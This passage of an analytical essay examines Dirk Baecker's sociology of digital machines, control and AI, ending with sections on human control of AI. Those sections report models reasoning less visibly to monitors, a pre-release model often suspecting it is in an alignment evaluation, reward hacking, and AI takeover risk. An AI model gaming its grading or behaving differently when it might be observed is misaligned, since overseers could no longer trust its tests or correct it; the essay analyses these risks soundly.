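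The essay nevertheless ends by saying that machines are close to taking over their own design from humans. This is compatible with Baecker's doubts about their autonomy, since a program might design a better program by calculation alone. It would make control harder for people who rely on memory, because each new design would make part of their experience obsolete.

### Behind the screen

In the congress paper *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, Baecker examined where users and machines meet. He borrowed a distinction from the computer scientist Frieder Nake, who describes a digital object as having a surface, which users can see and touch, and a hidden "subface". On an online bookshop's page, the surface consists of a cover, a price and a button. The subface is the computation that runs when someone presses the button.

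Baecker argues that such objects work by conditioning rather than causation. A hammer blow causes a nail to go in. A bookshop's page continually offers more possible causes and effects than anyone can take up, so the visitor has to choose. The choice makes the visitor easier for the machine to determine, and the machine responds with a new offer. Someone who clicks on a crime novel, for example, sees more crime novels. The page did not force the click, but the click helped shape what the visitor could choose next. Baecker also suspects that designers often use one appeal to outwit another, as when a page catches visitors' eyes before they have thought about what it offers.

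Conditioning makes control by memory harder. The bookkeeper could compare each entry with a piece of paper, but the visitor to the bookshop has no record of the books that a different history of clicks would have shown. A visitor alone can remember a series of choices but cannot tell how far the earlier ones shaped the later ones. Two visitors can learn something by comparing their screens.

Baecker still saw a large gap between such machines and living or social systems. Engineers could make the path from "if" to "then" as long as they liked and add machine learning to it, but the environment still set the timing of both ends. To become autonomous, a technical system would have to decide by its own operations what counted as information. This judgement applied to the artificial intelligence of around 2020, when most systems returned one output for each input, and set no limit on what later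 machines could do.

### Whose choices?

If machines follow the beat of their environment, it is puzzling that people treat them as though they made choices. Baecker explains this by drawing on Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist who also builds on Luhmann. By his account, she holds that users take advantage of the machine's opacity to attribute to it an ability to choose that exists only within the communication.

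Esposito (2017) argues in *Artificial Communication?* that programmers succeeded once they stopped imitating thought, much as people learned to fly only after they gave up building machines with flapping wings. A program can translate Chinese although neither it nor its programmers know the language. In her view, such programs reproduce communication, not intelligence. She maintains this position in her later book, *Artificial Communication* (Esposito, 2022).

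Her argument relies on the sociological concept of double contingency, a situation in which each of two parties could act differently and each takes this into account. Users of a simple machine meet only their own contingency, which the machine revises and reflects back to them. Esposito calls this "virtual contingency". Self-learning algorithms draw on what millions of people have written, linked and liked, so a surprising recommendation may come from other people's choices. She also holds that these algorithms develop a contingency of their own, citing AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players 4–1 in 2016. She leaves open whether dealing with such a machine counts as communication. Baecker's summary fits the first part of her account, in which machines reflect human contingency, better than the second, in which algorithms develop their own.

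If a recommendation reflects what people put in, they can influence it by changing the input, for example by correcting a false record. But if the machine has developed its own way of selecting, the same correction may have little effect or an unexpected one. Users will often face a mixture of the two and will have to find out by trial which predominates.

Harth and Lorenz compare Baecker with an earlier paper by Esposito and with Peter Fuchs, another sociologist in Luhmann's tradition. In 1991 Fuchs held that a participant in communication must distinguish information from its utterance, which he thought computers could not do. He therefore described communication with them as a special case in which only one side was conscious. In 2001 Esposito thought that somebody eventually had to understand the computer's output. She observed that people do not worry about boring or offending a machine.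 Baecker replaced these demands with his three conditions, but Harth and Lorenz apply their criticism of Luhmann's human model to him too.

They propose that communication succeeds when further communication takes it up. On this view, a customer who presses the order button has understood a book recommendation, regardless of what happened in anyone's mind or in the machine. This criterion is closer to Luhmann's definition than what Fuchs and Esposito require, and it is easier to observe. However, it has little to do with control, because the order shows that the recommendation worked but not whether the customer could judge it.

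Harth and Lorenz also ask whom people regard as their counterpart, AlphaGo or Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that built it. They expect society to recognise machines as participants by the time the first machine says "no". But a program may refuse because its operator told it to. When a program rejects an insurance claim, the customer can reword the claim and try again, using what other customers have learned about the program. If the company set the rule behind the refusal, the customer will do better to complain to the company or go to court.

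## 2025 and 2026: Learning machines and the debate about controlling AI

By 2025 Baecker no longer treated the machines' place in society as an open question. In *Im physikalischen Register*, an essay on the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli's social history of artificial intelligence, Baecker (2025) wrote that AI had probably already passed the test that mattered, the Durkheim test, which has since become his main measure of AI.

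### Fitting in

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if people could mistake its answers for a human being's. In 1989 the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star suggested a different test, named after Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. A machine passes her test if it can fit into a social community. An accounts department, for example, wants a new program to send doubtful invoices to the right colleague and to work with the habits of the office, and hardly cares whether the program could pass for a person.

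Baecker's wording of the test varies. In 2025 the machine has to prove useful in the work of a community, a standard that even a dishwasher meets. In 2026 it has to find its way cooperatively into social systems, which is more demanding. But this second test has no threshold for passing, and somebody has to decide whose opinion counts. Managers may think a scheduling program fits into a warehouse very well while the packers think it fits badly.

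Pasquinelli's history explains why Baecker thinks the machines have passed the Durkheim test. It runs from the English inventor Charles Babbage, who in 1832 described how manufacturers split work into simple steps to save labour, to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early model of a neural network. On this account, engineers modelled their machines on a division of labour that already existed, and Baecker concludes that the Durkheim test states the conditions under which anyone could develop AI. This makes the pass less impressive, since machines modelled on the division of labour are likely to pass a test based on it.

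Passing the test does not make a machine safe either. A con artist fits into a community better than many honest people do. The test measures a social skill but does not show how the machine or its owner will use that skill.

### An alien intelligence

Baecker (2026), in *Digitalisierung*, gives three reasons for no longer measuring machines against people. Once somebody has described a human skill exactly enough, engineers can copy it. Humans also commonly make statistical predictions, supposedly all that machines can do, because they could not live together without constantly telling the expected from the surprising. Finally, research showed that neural networks learn in a way that matches no known form of intelligence. Baecker therefore prefers the term "alien intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". His publisher, Suhrkamp (2026), adds that we have barely begun to understand this intelligence.

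If he is right, experience with people is a poor guide to machines. An employer who hears a candidate explain a contract clearly can assume that the candidate has read it. The same explanation from a program does not justify that assumption, so users have to check its abilities one by one. Anyone who relies on memory to control a machine therefore has to build much of that memory from nothing.

In the book, Baecker repeats Luhmann's conjecture that engineers might find it easier to give a machine consciousness than to teach it social behaviour. His example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which kept a conversation going only by answering every statement with a question. Today's language models can converse about almost anything, but nobody knows whether any of them is conscious. This supports Baecker's view that machines have found a place in communication but counts against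 Luhmann's conjecture.

The book's title appears with a line through it. Baecker explains that digitalisation takes place with society's help and against society, and that it conflicts with a society that increasingly depends on it. A review in the Berlin daily taz, *KI, Digitalisierung und Gesellschaft* (2026), sums this up by reversing the usual complaint and calling society the problem of digitalisation.

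Baecker also insists that nobody can compute society. He describes data as chance events that are held still for a moment and then enter into new relations with other data. He offers a "calculus of the situation" to demonstrate this, but says explicitly that it is not a proof. Yet he reports that a person's previous behaviour and current contacts predict about 40 per cent of the variance in that person's behaviour.

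The two claims are compatible. If 60 per cent of the variance remains, the typical forecast error falls only to √0.6, or about 77 per cent, of what it was. A forecaster who used to be wrong by 10 units would still be wrong by almost 8, so any one person would remain hard to predict.

An incalculable society cannot be forecast perfectly, but it can still be influenced, including by machines, because control in Baecker's sense does not require understanding. Many demagogues have moved crowds whose behavior they could not calculate.

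### The laboratory accident

In *Der Durkheim-Test*, a keynote at Data Week Leipzig on 1 June 2026, Baecker (2026) described AI as a laboratory accident characterized by opaque algorithms, learning data and unreliable machines. He credited the idea to Athanasios Karafillidis, whose essay on AI regulation, "Containment eines Laborunfalls", appeared in the German journal *Merkur* in 2026.

An English summary of the essay, Lara Translate's *Containment of a laboratory accident*, begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had planned a test run, not a product launch. The program became popular so quickly that the large technology companies dropped their caution and their reservations about ethics and technical maturity. They had invested billions and needed a mass product.

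Opacity has been part of Baecker's argument since 2007. "Learning data" is also the title of a chapter in his book, and the phrase makes sense if the meaning of a datum changes as more data are added. A bank can learn little about a borrower from a single late payment. After comparing that payment with 10,000 others, the bank may classify the borrower as a bad risk, although the borrower has done nothing further.

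The idea of the unreliable machine changes the argument most. According to the summary, a language model is unreliable even when it works exactly as its makers designed it, because it produces plausible text from a mixture of probability and chance. A mechanic can look for the worn seal in a leaking pump, but there may be nothing to repair when a model invents a court ruling. The user Baecker described in 2007 could not trace how a result came about, whereas a user who could trace every step of a language model might still find no fault.

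An unreliable part does not always make the whole unreliable, however. In his 2025 essay Baecker credits the mathematician John von Neumann with showing how to get reliable operations from unreliable components. Suppose three programs judge whether a signature is genuine, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

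3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. If all three programs learned from the same examples and stumble over the same signatures, the figure stays close to 10 per cent. Mathematicians are better off still, because a separate program can check an AI's proof line by line. The point about unreliability therefore applies best to legal advice, medical prognoses and other work for which no such independent check exists.

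The word "accident" is also only partly right. OpenAI may not have foreseen how popular ChatGPT would become, but other companies then chose to rush their own products to market. Unlike a germ that escapes from a laboratory, a chatbot needs a company to run it every day, and that company can restrict it or switch it off. "Containment" suggests that somebody outside the accident can confine it, which conflicts with the view Baecker took from White that anyone who tries to control the network is part of it.

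The idea nevertheless has a consequence for regulation. Product safety law commonly holds manufacturers liable for defects. If a machine errs without being defective, a regulator will achieve more by deciding where people may rely on it. For example, a hospital could let a model draft letters to patients but not set the dose of a drug. This follows from the premise about unreliability, though Karafillidis might draw the line elsewhere.

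### Three meanings of human control

Politicians, engineers and people who fear an AI takeover all talk about controlling AI, but they mean different things by it. Readers have to infer Baecker's position on each kind of control from his premises.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the agreement would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents and independent checks. Baecker has good reason to welcome disclosure, because it extends the memory on which control depends. For example, a hospital that hears about a wrong dose given elsewhere can learn from the mistake without first making it.

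Baecker would have more trouble with the idea that humans "keep" control, which implies that they have it now and hold it as a single party. In his account, people have never had one-sided control of computers, and they use computers to control one another. His theory also does not reserve the top of any hierarchy for humans. In the 2025 essay, he expects positions in a hierarchy to change places, as long as somebody or something provides diversity at the bottom, integration in the middle and orientation at the top.

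Burnham's demand can be defended against this criticism if it concerns authority, because a law can give a human the final decision even if that human does not understand the machine. But Baecker's theory shows that this authority may have little effect, since officials can reject a computed decision but will seldom know when they should. An official who signs 240 such decisions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and the program has selected which facts appear on the screen.

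Engineers usually use "control" to mean the ability to notice and stop unwanted behaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The institute says that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

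Baecker would hardly be surprised, since he has long held that nobody can fully understand a complex participant. But he separates understanding from control too sharply to address the institute's worry. A regulator in Ashby's sense has to recognise a disturbance before it can choose a response, and partial understanding helps it do so. People who lose a source of that understanding therefore lose some control, even if their understanding was never complete.

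Unlike human partners, machines can also be returned to an earlier state, which helps engineers. Developers can run one version of a model a thousand times from the same starting point and compare the results. Baecker derived the opacity of participants from the human case, and given his own term "alien intelligence", he should be cautious about applying that idea to machines.

One of the institute's test results comes very close to what he means by mutual control. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by the American company Anthropic, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was taking possible testers into account while they observed it. White's firms did much the same when they learned what a government agency looked for in their reports.

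The figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of this. It is also little guide to behaviour outside the tests unless one knows how often the model considers the same possibility in ordinary work. Suppose tests and ordinary tasks are equally common, and the model has the thought in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks. Then 96 of every 101 times it has the thought, or 95 per cent, are in tests. The thought would distinguish tests from ordinary work very well, and good conduct in the tests would be weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. If the model has the thought in 90 per cent of ordinary tasks, the share falls to 96 out of 186, or 52 per cent, and the thought barely distinguishes tests from ordinary work.

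The same result counts in the machine's favour on the Durkheim test. In 2011 Baecker required participants in communication to be aware of one another, and members of a community know when someone might be inspecting them. A machine that fits in better may therefore be harder to test. More testing does not solve this, because each test also gives the model, or its successors, more to respond to. The testers have more means of checking than ever but are less sure what the results mean, which is the control surplus on a small scale.

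Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, uses control in its most drastic sense. He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, *Forbes Australia* reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the way they are graded.

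Gaming of this kind fits Baecker's theory as easily as the tricks of loan applicants do. A machine takeover is harder to describe in his terms. Mutual control does not rule one out, since a prisoner who influences the guard still cannot leave. Baecker also holds that communication binds only those who could leave and that mere violence ends it. A machine that ruled by force would therefore end communication with its subjects, and his theory of control would no longer apply to them. The theory can be used to describe what people would lose in a takeover, but not to estimate how likely one is.

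### Errors without a second chance

Christiano's fear leads to a serious objection to control by memory, which depends on mistakes that people survive and correct. In the 2025 essay, Baecker writes that cybernetics treats success and failure as equally possible and gains all its knowledge of the world from the difference between them. If an AI system caused an irreversible failure, people would have no chance to use what they had learned.

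Suppose the chance of such a failure is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one failure in 50 years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. People relying on memory would grow more confident with each year that passed without a failure. But they would learn almost nothing from ten such years, because even with this risk the probability of ten years without a failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

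Baecker's work allows two replies. One draws on high-reliability organisations, his model for firms in 2007. Such organisations cannot risk learning from disasters, so they learn from small discrepancies. A reactor crew that investigates a sticking valve, for example, may prevent a meltdown. This reply is good where small failures have the same causes as large ones. It is weaker for a system that behaves differently when it might be under observation, because such a system could complete its trial period without showing a discrepancy worth investigating.

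The other reply is refusal, the new Luddism that Baecker wanted to keep available in 2011. But people have to refuse before the failure, and everyone who could cause it has to refuse too. If one company stops alone, its competitors can continue. Someone would need the power to bind them all, which is steering in the ordinary sense, and Baecker's concept of control deliberately leaves that out. Mutual control is therefore not enough for irreversible failures, and his theory has to be supplemented with ideas from politics.

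Baecker also proposes no rule for assigning responsibility. In the 2025 essay he attributes to cybernetics the view that nobody can decide whether a success or failure is due to a system's own operations or to the structures of its environment. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the supplier can blame the hospital's images and the hospital can blame the program, and both may be partly right. A court still has to decide who pays, but it can do so without settling every question of cause. For example, the law makes the owner of a dangerous animal liable for a bite that nobody could have foreseen. Responsibility can therefore be clear even when the cause is undecidable.

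Baecker pays more attention to power. Following Pasquinelli, he describes the programmers in the rich North and the large numbers of assistants in the Global South who supply the machines with data. He argues that new methods of computing had to raise productivity without endangering the existing hierarchy more than society would tolerate. He grants that the division of labour between humans and machines does not exclude domination, inequality and injustice, but adds that people also observe them as such. This is little help to a worker who labels images for a low wage, because the worker already knows the wage is low and needs a union, a labour law or another employer to raise it.
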